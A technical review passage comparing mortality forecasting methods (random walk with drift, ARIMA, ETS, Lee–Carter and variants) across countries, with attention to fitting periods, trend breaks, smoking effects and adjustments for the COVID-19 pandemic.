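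Every method's forecasts were too low on average, and the bias was almost as large as the MAFE, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The most accurate method for each sex was the one that forecast the largest gains. If progress had been slower, those larger forecast gains could have made it the least accurate.

The random walk with drift gave the most accurate forecasts of death rates for both sexes. Its average error for women was 4.2 deaths per 1,000 person-years, compared with 4.5 for ARIMA and 5.0 for ETS. Shang measured errors in the rates themselves, not their logarithms, so the oldest ages, where rates are highest, dominate these averages. A method can be slightly more accurate at those ages and still forecast life expectancy at birth slightly less accurately.

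### Why the interval ranking differs

For men, ETS had the largest point error but the best interval score. The score rewards intervals that are wide enough to allow for the method's own errors, and a rough calculation suggests that the ETS intervals were much wider than the others. Suppose every error equals the average error, E, and every outcome falls outside an 80% interval that extends w years on either side of the forecast. The interval score is then:

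2w + 10(E − w)

Solving for w gives about 2.3 years for ETS, 1.3 for ARIMA and 1.2 for the random walk with drift. These figures are only approximate, because both the errors and the widths grow with the horizon. ETS had larger errors on average, but its intervals came closer to including the outcomes.

The same calculation for women gives about 1.0 year for the random walk with drift, 1.3 for ARIMA and 1.8 for ETS. ARIMA had the best score because its intervals were wider than the random walk's and its forecasts were more accurate than ETS's.

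In the 14-country test, by contrast, the random walk's intervals were by far the widest of the three, because many of the series included the epidemics and wars of earlier centuries. Shang's series began in 1922, and the intervals came from simulated future scores and death rates. The width of a univariate method's intervals in one model is therefore not a reliable guide to their width in another.

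Shang's conclusion that the robust version gives better intervals than the standard one doesn't hold for every method. Excluding outlying years improved the random walk's interval score for women from 13.50 to 8.04. For men, it worsened ARIMA's score from 9.40 to 11.52, even though the point forecasts improved. This is probably because a model estimated without its most unusual years predicts less variation, so its intervals become narrower.

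### ARIMA and the random walk in 16 countries

Shang (2016) also tested the standard multilevel model on 16 countries, in a paper with the same main title as the UK study. The paper compared only automatic ARIMA and the random walk with drift, again over horizons of 1 to 30 years. The table gives averages over all countries and horizons, and every row except the last is in years of life expectancy.

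| Measure | Women: ARIMA | Women: random walk with drift | Men: ARIMA | Men: random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAFE | 1.65 | 2.57 | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| Bias | +1.30 | +2.53 | +2.13 | +1.66 |
| Interval score | 7.76 | 14.95 | 10.49 | 7.66 |
| MAFE for death rates, per 1,000 person-years | 4.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In the published version, Shang recommends ARIMA for women and the random walk with drift for men, for both life expectancy and death rates. The life expectancy results clearly support this. For men's death rates, the two methods have the same average error, and the random walk does better only on the interval score.

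Averaged over both sexes, ARIMA's error for life expectancy was 1.92 years and the random walk's was 2.21, so a forecaster who wants a single method for this model would choose ARIMA on these data. In the robust UK model, the random walk had the lower average error, at 1.68 years against ARIMA's 1.82.

Switching from ARIMA to the random walk lowered the life expectancy forecasts for women by an average of 1.23 years and raised those for men by 0.47. A change in the forecast of the shared scores would normally move both sexes in the same direction, so the opposite movements must come at least partly from the sex-specific scores. Neither method forecast the gap between the sexes well. ARIMA's gap was 0.83 years too wide on average, and the random walk's was 0.87 years too narrow. ARIMA's error in the gap raised the forecasts for women, and the random walk's raised those for men, and each method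 did well for the sex whose forecasts were raised.

In a multilevel model, both sexes share one trend, which helps keep their forecasts from diverging. Following the recommendation literally, with ARIMA for women and the random walk for men, would produce two different forecasts of that shared trend, which could diverge over several decades. It would be more consistent to choose one method for the shared scores and, if necessary, a different one for the sex-specific scores.

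### How the errors grow with the horizon

The averages over 30 horizons weight every horizon equally, although each country has 30 forecasts for one year ahead and only one for 30 years ahead. Horizons of 21 to 30 years therefore have a third of the weight in the average but supply only 12% of the forecasts. All of those forecasts start within the first ten years of the test, so the ranking depends heavily on the trend at that time.

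Shang doesn't give separate results for ARIMA and the random walk at each horizon, but a comparison with a Bayesian method includes the multilevel model's errors for forecasts made from data up to 1979. The next table gives the average error over the 16 countries, in years of life expectancy.

| Year forecast | Horizon | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 5 years | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| 1989 | 10 years | 1.58 | 0.83 |
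| 1994 | 15 years | 2.10 | 1.22 |
| 1999 | 20 years | 2.44 | 1.72 |
| 2004 | 25 years | 3.14 | 2.53 |
| 2009 | 30 years | 3.57 | 3.20 |

Shang does not name the univariate method behind these figures. It was probably the random walk with drift, because the errors are larger for women than for men, as they are in that method's overall averages, whereas ARIMA's errors are larger for men.

The women's forecasts were already more than a year off after five years. Their error then grew by about 0.1 years per year, and extending that trend back to a horizon of zero gives an error of about 0.6 years. This suggests a jump-off error, which is possible because the multilevel model starts from fitted death rates, as Lee and Carter's original method does. If the starting life expectancy was too low, a method that forecasts faster gains would look better partly because it made up for the low start. Starting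 every forecast from the last observed death rates would remove this advantage and might shrink the difference between ARIMA and the random walk for women.

For men, the error was small at first but grew faster at longer horizons. It rose by 0.21 years between the 5-year and 10-year horizons and by 0.67 years between the 25-year and 30-year horizons. If the error in the yearly trend were constant, the forecast error would grow by the same amount each year, so the faster growth suggests that gains in men's life expectancy were speeding up.

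The errors behind these averages differ widely between countries. After 30 years, the error for men was 5.97 years in Australia and 0.94 in the United States. For women, it was 5.10 years in France and 1.91 in Denmark. Each of these figures is the error of a single forecast, because only one forecast origin was used.

### The Australian states

In the same study, Shang applied the multilevel model to six Australian states, using data from 1950 to 2003. One version modelled the states with both sexes combined, and another modelled women and men in every state. The table gives the life expectancy results averaged over the six states.

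| Population | MAFE: ARIMA | MAFE: random walk with drift | Interval score: ARIMA | Interval score: random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes combined | 2.75 | 2.48 | 18.38 | 14.60 |
| Women | 1.78 | 1.78 | 8.06 | 6.86 |
| Men | 3.87 | 3.63 | 31.23 | 23.20 |

With both sexes combined, the random walk had a smaller error than ARIMA in every state. For women, the two methods tied, whereas ARIMA had a large advantage in the 16-country test.

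The result for men depends on Queensland, where the random walk's error was 2.84 years and ARIMA's was 4.09. Without Queensland, the averages are 3.79 and 3.82. ARIMA was slightly more accurate for both sexes in New South Wales and Victoria, the two most populous states, so its results would look better in population-weighted averages than in these simple ones.

The interval scores are more consistent, with the random walk ahead for both sexes in all six states. This reverses the 16-country result for women, where the random walk's score was almost twice ARIMA's. The shorter fitting period is one likely reason. The first forecasts used only 24 years of data, all after 1949, so the random walk's drift reflected fairly recent progress, and ARIMA had very little data for choosing between models.

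### Swapping the forecast of the Lee–Carter index

The Lee–Carter model has only one index to forecast, so swapping one forecasting method for another is especially simple. In *The Comparison of Random Walk with Drift and SES*, Al Kafi and Sihombing (2022) compared the random walk with drift and simple exponential smoothing on Indonesian death rates, using United Nations estimates for 13 five-year periods from 1950–1955 to 2010–2015. The average error in the index was 0.169 for the random walk and 1.576 for exponential smoothing.

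This result is very weak evidence about forecasting, because Al Kafi and Sihombing measured how well each method fitted, one step at a time, the same periods they used to estimate it. They found that the best smoothing parameter was α = 1, which turns simple smoothing into a random walk without drift, so its error in each period is the change in the index. Because the index fell in every period, the average error must equal the size of the drift, which is also 1.576. The comparison therefore shows that the index had a trend. Holt's method or a damped trend would have made a fairer comparison.

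In the Indonesian estimates, one more period of drift lowers the forecast death rate by 16% for infants, whose b(x) is 0.111, but by only 1.6% at ages 85–89, where b(x) is 0.010. The choice between the two methods therefore makes little difference at the oldest ages over one period.

A Lee–Carter index is itself an estimate, and errors in it can affect the choice of ARIMA model. Steeghs (2020) simulated this in a master's thesis and found that estimation error influenced the selection of a model for the index in two of four cases. The algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the true index is a random walk with drift d and yearly error e(t), and the estimated index also contains a temporary error u(t). The change in the estimated index is:

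d + e(t) + u(t) − u(t−1)

An unusually high estimate raises this year's change and lowers next year's, so successive changes are negatively correlated. The estimated index then behaves like an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with drift, even though the true index is a random walk. If u(t) has half the standard deviation of e(t), the correlation is −0.17, which is too small to detect reliably in 50 yearly changes. Larger errors are more likely in small populations and would make the correlation easier to detect.

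Lim, Pathmanathan and Dabo-Niang (2025), in *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation*, modelled the ages at which people in a life table die, for women and men in 31 European countries and regions. Their model has seven series of scores for women and four for men, each with 28 yearly values from 1983 to 2010. To forecast the scores, they chose between ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift and automatic ARIMA. They acknowledge that the random walk with drift often fits such series well, but left it out because earlier research had found that ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift worked well in most of Western Europe.

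Lim and colleagues forecast 2011 to 2018 and kept whichever ARIMA version had the smaller error in those same years, which gives the flexible approach an advantage that a real forecaster would not have. The study comes from a different research group than Shang's and covers both sexes, but it did not include a random walk, so it cannot confirm or contradict Shang's pattern.

Two other recent models each use a single univariate method for their scores: exponential smoothing in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) and ARIMA in *Functional regression with randomized signatures* (2025). Shang and Haberman used ETS in the main version of their Australian model, but also tried ARIMA and the random walk with and without drift. Because of Shang's involvement, their study is not an independent check on the pattern.

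Comparisons between whole models do not show which univariate method works best either. In *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)*, for example, a Hyndman–Ullah model with ARIMA forecasts had a smaller bias than Lee–Carter. But it also had six components to Lee–Carter's one, so the smaller bias may not be due to the ARIMA forecasts.

### Is the split by sex a stable finding?

The evidence that the random walk with drift is more accurate than ARIMA is stronger for men than for women. For men's life expectancy, the random walk had a smaller average error in the UK, in the 16 countries and in the Australian states, although the last result depends on Queensland. It was also more accurate for men in the 14-country test, which forecast life expectancy directly. For women, the random walk was more accurate in ten of those 14 countries, but ARIMA was more accurate in the 16-country study.

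These four results are far from independent. The 16-country study covers the UK, Australia and, except for Iceland, every country represented in the 14-country test. The same author ran all the tests with the same automatic ARIMA software, and the test years overlap. Agreement between the results shows that the pattern is not an accident of one table, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups working on different periods.

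The length of the fitting period may explain part of ARIMA's advantage for women. In the standard multilevel model, ARIMA's error was smaller than the random walk's by 0.92 years in the 16 countries, nine of which have data from before 1900. The difference was 0.31 years in the UK, where the data begin in 1922, and zero in the Australian states, where they begin in 1950. Old data can slow the random walk's drift, while ARIMA can follow a more recent pace of change. But the populations also differ, and the 14-country test used equally long series without finding the same advantage. Running the random walk on the 16 countries twice, once with the full series and once with data from 1950, would separate the effect of the fitting period from that of the populations.

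Differences in random variation are a less convincing explanation. Men's death rates vary more, which should favour a method with fewer parameters to estimate, but in the 16 countries their variance is only 10% to 24% higher than women's (5% to 11% for the standard deviation). That seems too little to reverse the ranking.

The period probably matters more. In many rich countries, men's life expectancy rose slowly in the 1950s and 1960s, largely because of smoking and heart disease, and then rose faster. A method that followed men's recent pace around 1980 would have been too pessimistic, while the long-run average was closer to what happened. Women had made steadier progress, so their recent pace was a better guide. The gap between the sexes has since narrowed in most of these countries, so a method that follows recent trends would now tend to raise its forecasts for men relative to those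 for women. ARIMA did the opposite in Shang's test.

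## What happens when the trend bends or the last year is abnormal?

A random walk with drift takes its slope from the first and last years of the fitting period, and its starting point from the last year. Its forecasts go wrong when the pace of improvement changes or when either of those two years is unusual. ARIMA and exponential smoothing can adapt to a change of pace, but they can also extrapolate a temporary shock as if it were a lasting change.

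### Moving the first or last year

US life expectancy shows how much the choice of first and last year affects the drift. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, it was 70.8 years in 1970, 75.4 in 1990, 76.8 in 2000, 78.7 in 2010, 78.8 in 2019, 76.4 in 2021 and 78.4 in 2023. The table gives the drift, in years of life expectancy per calendar year, for each combination of first and last year.

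| First year | Last year 2010 | Last year 2019 | Last year 2021 | Last year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1990 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2000 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2010 | – | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

A forecaster with data up to 2019 could defend any of the four starting years. Starting in 2000 instead of 2010 raises the 30-year-ahead forecast by 2.8 years.

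An abnormal last year does more damage than an abnormal first year because it shifts the starting point as well as the slope. If the last value is off by u and the fitting period has T yearly changes, the forecast h years ahead is off by:

u(1 + h/T)

An error of the same size in the first value changes the forecast by only uh/T, in the opposite direction. A longer fitting period reduces the effect of either error on the slope, but an error in the last value still shifts the starting point of the forecast by its full amount.

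The starting point can matter more than the slope even without a crisis. Rabbi and Mazzuco (2018), in *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*, made 40-year Lee–Carter forecasts of life expectancy for Latvian women from two fitting periods. The forecast was 80.3 years for 2050 with data for 1970–2010, and 81.9 years for 2053 with data for 1970–2013. The average forecast gain hardly changed, from 0.07 to 0.08 years per year. Most of the difference arose because life expectancy rose by 1.3 years between 2010 and 2013, about six times the first forecast's average rate.

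More flexible models can be even more sensitive to the choice of data period. For Estonian women, the Hyndman–Ullah method forecast that life expectancy would rise from 81.3 to 84.2 years when the data covered 1959–2013. With data for 1970–2010, it forecast that life expectancy 40 years later would be below its 2010 level.

### Letting the data choose the fitting period

One remedy is to fit the model only to the most recent stretch of steady decline. Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002), in *Age-Time Interactions in Mortality Projection*, developed a rule for finding where that stretch begins. It keeps the last year fixed and works as follows:

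1. Fit the Lee–Carter model to every possible fitting period.
2. Measure how badly each fitted model reproduces the observed deaths by age.
3. Replace the estimated index with a straight line and measure the misfit again.
4. Divide the second misfit by the first, after adjusting both for the number of estimated quantities. A ratio close to 1 means that the straight line costs little accuracy.
5. Choose the first year for which the ratio is substantially lower than for earlier first years.

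In Australian data for 1907–1999, the rule gave 1968 as the first year of the fitting period. Mortality had been almost constant in the 1960s because rising deaths from chronic diseases offset the fall in deaths from infections. Chronic disease deaths began to fall around 1970. Starting in 1950, a common choice, gave one of the worst fits to a straight line because it put the flat decade in the middle of the fitting period.

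Booth and colleagues used the 1968–1999 data to forecast that Australian life expectancy would rise from 79.6 years in 1999 to 92.0 in 2050, with a 95% interval of 85.1 to 99.8. The official projection for 2051 was 84.9, because the statistical agency assumed that gains would slow to zero. The published version of their work, *Applying Lee-Carter under conditions of variable mortality decline*, reports that the changes to the method halved the forecast error for Australia.

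A larger test supports shorter fitting periods. *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, 2006) fitted models to data up to 1985 for ten countries and forecast 1986–2000. It varied the fitting period separately from the other parts of the Lee–Carter method. The errors below come from versions that start the forecast from observed death rates and do not adjust the estimated index.

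| First year of the fitting period | Mean absolute error in life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1900 (1921 for Australia and Canada) | 0.83 years |
| 1950 | 0.75 years |
| Chosen by the rule, between 1962 and 1976 | 0.48 years |

The rule reduced the error by about 40% compared with the longest fitting period. However, all these forecasts started in 1985, and mortality then kept falling at its recent pace. Booth and colleagues caution that results may differ over longer horizons.

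The rule can also leave very little data. For Swedish men and Canadian women, it gave a fitting period of 1976–1985, which contains only nine yearly changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.25 years of life expectancy, the standard error of the drift is 0.08 years per year, and an error of that size adds up to 2.5 years over three decades. Standard intervals also leave out uncertainty about which first year is right.

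Structural break tests estimate when the slope of a trend changed. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2026) applies the Bai-Perron test, a standard test for multiple breaks, to the yearly changes in national mortality. The forecast then uses only the drift since the last break.

A break can also change which type of model seems right. *A Mortality Model for Multi-populations* (2020) cites a 2008 finding that a trend line with a bend in the 1970s may fit the mortality indexes of Canada, England and the United States better than a random walk does. A test that allows only for a straight trend line can misclassify a series that returns to a bent one as a random walk. A forecaster who chooses the bent trend line must assume it will not bend again.

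Breaks are hard to establish in series of ordinary length, and recent breaks, which affect the forecast most, are the hardest to detect. In a 2016 study of many mortality models, van Berkum, Antonio and Vellekoop found that allowing for several breaks could make projections less sensitive to the fitting period. Doing so had little effect on how the models ranked in tests on past data, often because the evidence for a break was still too weak.

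### Why forecasts for men were too low

In the ten-country test, all five methods forecast too little improvement for men, but none had a statistically significant bias for women. The table shows the average bias for 1986–2000, in years of life expectancy. A positive figure means the forecasts were too low.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter, longest fitting period | +0.77 | −0.28 |
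| Lee–Miller, from 1950 | +1.03 | +0.04 |
| Booth–Maindonald–Smith, first year chosen by the rule | +0.62 | −0.15 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, from 1950 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| De Jong–Tickle, from 1950 | +0.96 | −0.05 |

Smoking explains much of the difference between the sexes. Men in rich countries took up cigarettes in large numbers decades before women, and most of the resulting deaths from lung cancer and heart disease came decades later. Men's gains stalled in the 1950s and 1960s, then sped up as smoking declined and treatment for heart disease improved.

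Suppose, as a simplified example, that men's life expectancy rises by 0.05 years per year from 1950 to 1970 and by 0.25 from then on. A random walk with drift fitted to 1950–1985 has a drift of 0.14, and its forecasts for the next 15 years are too low by an average of 0.9 years, close to the Lee–Miller bias. Starting the fit in 1970 would remove this bias. Starting in 1950 could be worse for men than using the whole century because the 1950–1970 stall then makes up a larger share of the fitting period.

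Faster improvement at older ages also made Lee–Carter forecasts too pessimistic, as *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) notes.

Women's trends can bend too. Danish women's life expectancy almost stagnated in the 1980s and early 1990s because smoking was widespread among those born between the world wars. In the ten-country test, which started in 1985, every method's forecasts for Danish women were too high, by between 0.4 and 1.5 years. *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements* (Bohk-Ewald and Rau, 2017) fitted several models to data for 1965–1990 and forecast 1991–2011. Its Lee–Carter forecasts for Danish women were instead too low, because the stagnation had ended.

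In Bohk-Ewald and Rau's test, the Lee–Carter method's 80% prediction intervals, which did not allow for a change in slope, failed mainly for men. They contained every outcome for British women and 86% of outcomes for Danish women, but 62% for British men and none for Danish men, whose slow gains sped up in the 1990s.

Bohk-Ewald and Rau dealt with this by letting Danish mortality converge towards Sweden's, which was lower and had improved faster. For Danish women, the largest error in any forecast year was then 0.8 years in their model and 1.0 in a version of Lee–Carter that also used Swedish data. They acknowledge that the choice of reference country is subjective. They also chose Sweden after the Danish recovery, and a forecaster in 1990 would have had less reason to expect convergence.

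### The slowdown since about 2010

Since about 2010, life expectancy has risen more slowly in many rich countries, so forecasts that extend earlier gains have been too high. Life expectancy in the United States rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019. A random walk with drift fitted to 1970–2010 would have forecast 80.5 years for 2019, 1.7 years above the actual figure.

In the UK, the errors have the opposite sign from those of the 1990s, and they are again larger for men. The next table uses life expectancies from the Office for National Statistics, each covering three years. The random walk with drift runs from 1980–82 to 2010–12.

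| | 1980–82 | 2010–12 | Forecast for 2017–19 | Actual 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Women | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 83.1 |

The forecasts are too high by 1.1 years for men and 0.9 years for women after only seven years, and the pandemic did not contribute to the error. Men's life expectancy had been rising unusually fast while smoking and heart disease were declining, so its growth had more room to slow.

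A forecast made just before the pandemic again depended heavily on the fitting period. British men's life expectancy had risen by 0.23 years per year since 1980–82 but by only 0.10 since 2010–12. Thirty years ahead, the two slopes give forecasts of 86.4 and 82.4 years. Seven years of slow gains are weak evidence of a permanent change, but ignoring them would have meant assuming an immediate return to the old pace. Holt's method would have given a slope between the two.

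In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas forecast a slowdown across birth cohorts in 23 high-income countries. Life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years per birth year from the 1900 cohort to the 1938 cohort. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37% to 52% smaller, depending on the method, and no cohort reaches a life expectancy of 100.

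More than half of this slowdown comes from mortality below age 5, which has already been observed, so that part of the result does not depend on a forecast. The finding is therefore compatible with steady progress at older ages, and it does not show that the weak gains since 2010 will last. The part from adult mortality relies on extrapolation and would be too pessimistic if old-age mortality started to fall faster.

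### A forecast that starts in 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic made the last observation abnormal almost everywhere. The next table shows forecasts of US life expectancy from 2021, when it was 76.4 years, down from 78.8 in 2019. The two methods with a trend start in 2019 with an assumed level of 78.8 and an assumed trend of 0.10, and use α = 0.8 and β* = 0.25. Simple smoothing starts from the same level and uses the same α.

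| Method | 2023 | 2031 | 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift, 2000–2019 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Random walk with drift, 2000–2021 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant, θ = −0.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Simple smoothing | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Holt's method | 75.7 | 72.3 | 63.9 |

The random walk with drift carries the whole loss forward and turns the drift slightly negative. By 2051 its forecast is 6.4 years lower than if the data had stopped in 2019. The ARIMA model's moving-average term treats part of the last shock as temporary, so the forecast recovers by half a year in 2022 and then follows the same negative drift.

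Holt's method does worst because two bad years pull its trend from +0.10 to −0.42 years per year, and it projects that decline indefinitely. An ARIMA model with d = 2 and no constant would behave similarly. Damping limits the further fall to 3.6 years, but the forecast still levels off well below the 2021 figure. These numbers depend on the smoothing parameters, and a smaller β* would make the trend respond less to the two bad years.

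Actual life expectancy in 2023 was 78.4 years. The forecast that ignored the pandemic was 0.8 years too high, while the random walk fitted to 2021 was 2.0 years too low and Holt's method 2.7 years too low.

### Ways to remove the pandemic

Dropping 2020 and 2021 gives the first row of the table. This assumes that mortality returns at once to its earlier path, which makes the first few forecasts too optimistic. A compromise is to start from the 2021 value but keep the pre-pandemic drift, so that the pandemic doesn't affect the slope. The forecast for 2051 is still only 79.6 years because the method treats the loss of life expectancy as permanent.

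The effect of dummy variables, which Lee and Carter used for the 1918 influenza epidemic, depends on where the abnormal years fall in the series. If the series ends in 2021, giving 2020 and 2021 each its own temporary effect produces the same forecast as dropping them. If it extends to 2023, dummies for 2020 to 2022 leave the estimated drift of a random walk unchanged, because the drift depends only on the first and last values.

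The dummies still affect the prediction interval. Suppose ordinary yearly changes in US life expectancy have a standard deviation of 0.15 years. Including the changes from 2020 to 2023 raises the estimated standard deviation to about 0.53, while the dummies keep it near 0.17. Without the dummies, the 80% interval thirty years ahead extends 5.6 years either side of the forecast, because the model treats pandemics as frequent, permanent shocks. The interval extends 1.8 years either side when the dummies are included, but it then leaves out the risk of pandemics.

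A third approach adds a separate term for the pandemic. Van Berkum, Melenberg and Vellekoop (2022), in *Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic using granular mortality data*, estimated the ordinary trend for five European countries from 1970 to 2019. They then used weekly deaths to estimate an additional effect for 2020 and 2021, with its own pattern by age. Their forecasts combine the ordinary trend with scenarios for how the pandemic effect develops.

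The pandemic's separate age pattern matters in any Lee–Carter-type model. In the five countries, mortality had improved most below age 20, so the ordinary index has its strongest effect there. If the forecaster used that index to model the pandemic too, the model would raise children's death rates by the largest percentage. The pandemic actually had a negligible effect on the youngest, and its effect increased with age.

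Van Berkum and colleagues also describe simpler alternatives. Some researchers give the pandemic years less weight when they estimate the model, and others treat the pandemic as a temporary jump in the index. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) extends a random walk with drift by adding a jump whose effect lingers and whose size can vary by age and cause of death. Its data cover 1968–2023 and contain one such event, which is consistent with a yearly probability anywhere between about 0.05% and 10%, so they give little indication of how often to expect another.

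Deciding when the pandemic ended is also difficult. Niewiadomski, Wojtasik and Łyszczarz (2026), in *Beyond death counts*, estimated excess deaths, the number above what earlier trends implied, in 28 European countries:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 countries | 451,869 | 562,798 | 421,595 | 103,771 |
| Bulgaria | 16,315 | 41,238 | 10,101 | −6,719 |
| Finland | 713 | 2,418 | 7,359 | 5,571 |

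A forecast for Bulgaria that starts in 2021 begins far too low, while one that starts in 2023 may begin slightly too high. Bulgaria's deaths may have been below the trend in 2023 partly because the pandemic had already killed many frail people. In Finland, 2020 was close to normal and 2022 was the worst year, so dropping the same two years everywhere would leave some countries with an abnormal starting point. The choice of starting year matters more for men, whose age-standardized excess death rate over the four years was about twice that of women (127 against 61 per 100,000).

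### How much the expected deaths depend on the method

Estimates of excess deaths depend on a forecast of deaths without the pandemic, so they provide a short-horizon comparison of methods. Niewiadomski and colleagues averaged straight lines fitted to several periods between 2010 and 2019, separately by country, sex and five-year age group. They repeated the forecasts with ARIMA and ETS models chosen by the Akaike criterion.

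The ARIMA and ETS forecasts typically differed from the regression forecasts by about 3–5%. Below age 25, where death rates are so low that a small absolute change is a large percentage, the median difference was 8–13%. All the methods gave similar forecasts from age 65 upwards, where most deaths occur. Adding a curve to the regression changed the forecasts more than switching to ARIMA or ETS did. With 2010–2019 data, the curved version differed from the straight one by more than 23% in the youngest group.

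These forecasts extend only four years, too short a period for the methods' results to diverge much. Even so, uncertainty about the trend was large relative to the excess in 2023. For each sex, the 95% interval for that year's total excess included zero.

The choice of 2010–2019 as the fitting period also affects the estimate of excess deaths. Where mortality improved more slowly after 2010, a line fitted to that decade gives more expected deaths, and therefore fewer excess deaths, than one fitted to 2002–2019. Niewiadomski and colleagues compared the two periods, and the shorter one had the better Akaike score in every comparison, but scores from 10 and 18 years of data are not comparable.

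Accounting for an ageing population can matter even more. For Germany in 2020–2021, Niewiadomski and colleagues estimated 64,619 excess deaths. They cite an earlier study that estimated 54,740 after adjusting for age and 128,557 without the adjustment.

### Countries where life expectancy stagnated or fell

The trend bent more than once in parts of Central and Eastern Europe. Rabbi and Mazzuco studied Belarus, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. All except Hungary and Slovakia had a mortality crisis in the 1990s, which was particularly severe in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The table compares three of their 40-year forecasts for women with the latest observed life expectancy, from 2013 or 2014.

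| Country | Latest value | Lee–Carter | Booth–Maindonald–Smith | United Nations method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 78.4 | Below latest | Below latest | 80.0 |
| Estonia | 81.3 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| Hungary | 79.2 | 83.2 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| Latvia | 78.7 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Russia | 76.5 | Below latest | Below latest | 79.1 |
| Ukraine | 76.2 | Below latest | Below latest | 79.2 |

For Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, most versions of Lee–Carter forecast that women's life expectancy in 40 years will be below its current level. Rabbi and Mazzuco count such forecasts as failures, which is a judgement about plausibility because the outcome can't be checked yet. But the forecasts do extend a past crisis into a period when life expectancy was rising again. In Belarus, it rose by 1.9 years between 2010 and 2014.

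The rule for choosing the fitting period has the opposite problem in the Baltic countries. Rabbi and Mazzuco found that the last 20 years of data mattered most, and those years begin in or near the crisis. The fitted trend therefore includes the rebound, and the rule's forecast for Estonian women is five years above the original Lee–Carter forecast. A recovery can look linear for two decades, but it cannot continue at the same pace once mortality has returned to its earlier path.

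The United Nations method forecasts life expectancy directly, using a random walk whose drift depends on the current level. It estimates the drift at each level partly from other countries' experience, so a national crisis has less influence on the long-run path. Its forecasts rose for all nine countries, with wider prediction intervals for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

Forecasts can depend heavily on the fitting period even without a crisis in the 1990s, as the example of Hungarian men shows. Their life expectancy was about 66 years in 1960 and 65 in 1990, then rose to 72.3 by 2014. A random walk with drift on life expectancy gives about 77 years for 2054 if the fitting period starts in 1960, and about 84 if it starts in 1990. The lower forecast includes three decades of stagnation in the drift, while the higher one assumes that a rapid recovery, about 40% of which came from falling cardiovascular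 mortality, will continue for another 40 years.

The more elaborate models' forecasts for Hungarian men varied just as widely. For 2054, three versions of Lee–Carter forecast life expectancy at birth below its 2014 level, Lee–Miller forecast 74.8 years, and the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method, which follows recent years most closely, forecast 83.0. In the original Lee–Carter results, men who reach 65 would have 25.0 years left in 2054, up from 14.6 in 2014, yet life expectancy at birth would fall. Both could be true only if roughly half of all men died before 65, so either the published figures contain a mistake or the model failed.

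## Do richer models and machine learning beat the simple benchmarks?

Some richer models probably do beat the simple benchmarks, but few studies have tested this conclusively. A conclusive test would check whether the richer model is more accurate at least ten years ahead than a properly specified simple benchmark, such as a random walk with drift on log death rates. Many studies compare only with the Lee–Carter method or forecast only a few years ahead. Several of the models that do well over long horizons are fitted to many populations at once, which helps compensate for each country's short series.

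### Why beating Lee–Carter proves little

Shang and Haberman compared their death-count method with random walks with and without drift on Australian data. They applied both walks to each age separately, using the same transformed data as their own model: the logarithm of each age's share of life-table deaths, relative to the average across ages. The first forecasts started from 1994. The table gives the average percentage error in deaths by age, over horizons of 1 to 20 years.

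| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Death-count model, six components, ETS | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| Death-count model, six components, random walk with drift | 16.5 | 23.6 |
| Random walk with drift at each age | 16.6 | 23.6 |
| Death-count model, one or two components, ETS | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Lee–Carter | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| Random walk without drift at each age | 30.0 | 38.2 |

The best version of the model had a 12% lower error than the random walk with drift for women and a 22% lower error for men. Lee–Carter's error was about 60% higher than the random walk's for both sexes. In this test, a new model would have needed an error nearly 40% lower than Lee–Carter's to match the random walk with drift.

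The principal components contributed little by themselves. When Shang and Haberman forecast the six scores with a random walk with drift, the errors were almost identical to those of separate random walks at each age, as expected from the algebra of such models. The improvement came from forecasting the scores with ETS. They did not try ETS separately at each age, so it is unclear from this test whether the components are necessary.

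The number of components also matters. Shang and Haberman's standard rule, which keeps enough components to explain 85% of the variation, selected one for women and two for men, and that version did worse than the random walk with drift. They tried six as a sensitivity check and recommended it after seeing the test results, although earlier research had also used six. Their 80% prediction intervals improved more than the point forecasts did, with interval scores of 232 for women and 371 for men, compared with 703 and 783 for the random walk with drift. They write that the random walk without drift gives better point forecasts than the one with drift, but their figures show the one with drift did better.

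Dastranj and Kolář (2023), in *Age-Gender-Country-Specific Death Rates Modelling and Forecasting*, report that a regression model for both sexes and several countries was more accurate than Lee–Carter and its multi-population extension by Li and Lee. The regression relates each age's log death rate to average log rates for the country and for all countries together. Dastranj and Kolář forecast those averages using random walks with drift. Because this benchmark supplies the trend, any gain comes from how the model links ages and countries.

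### Machine learning

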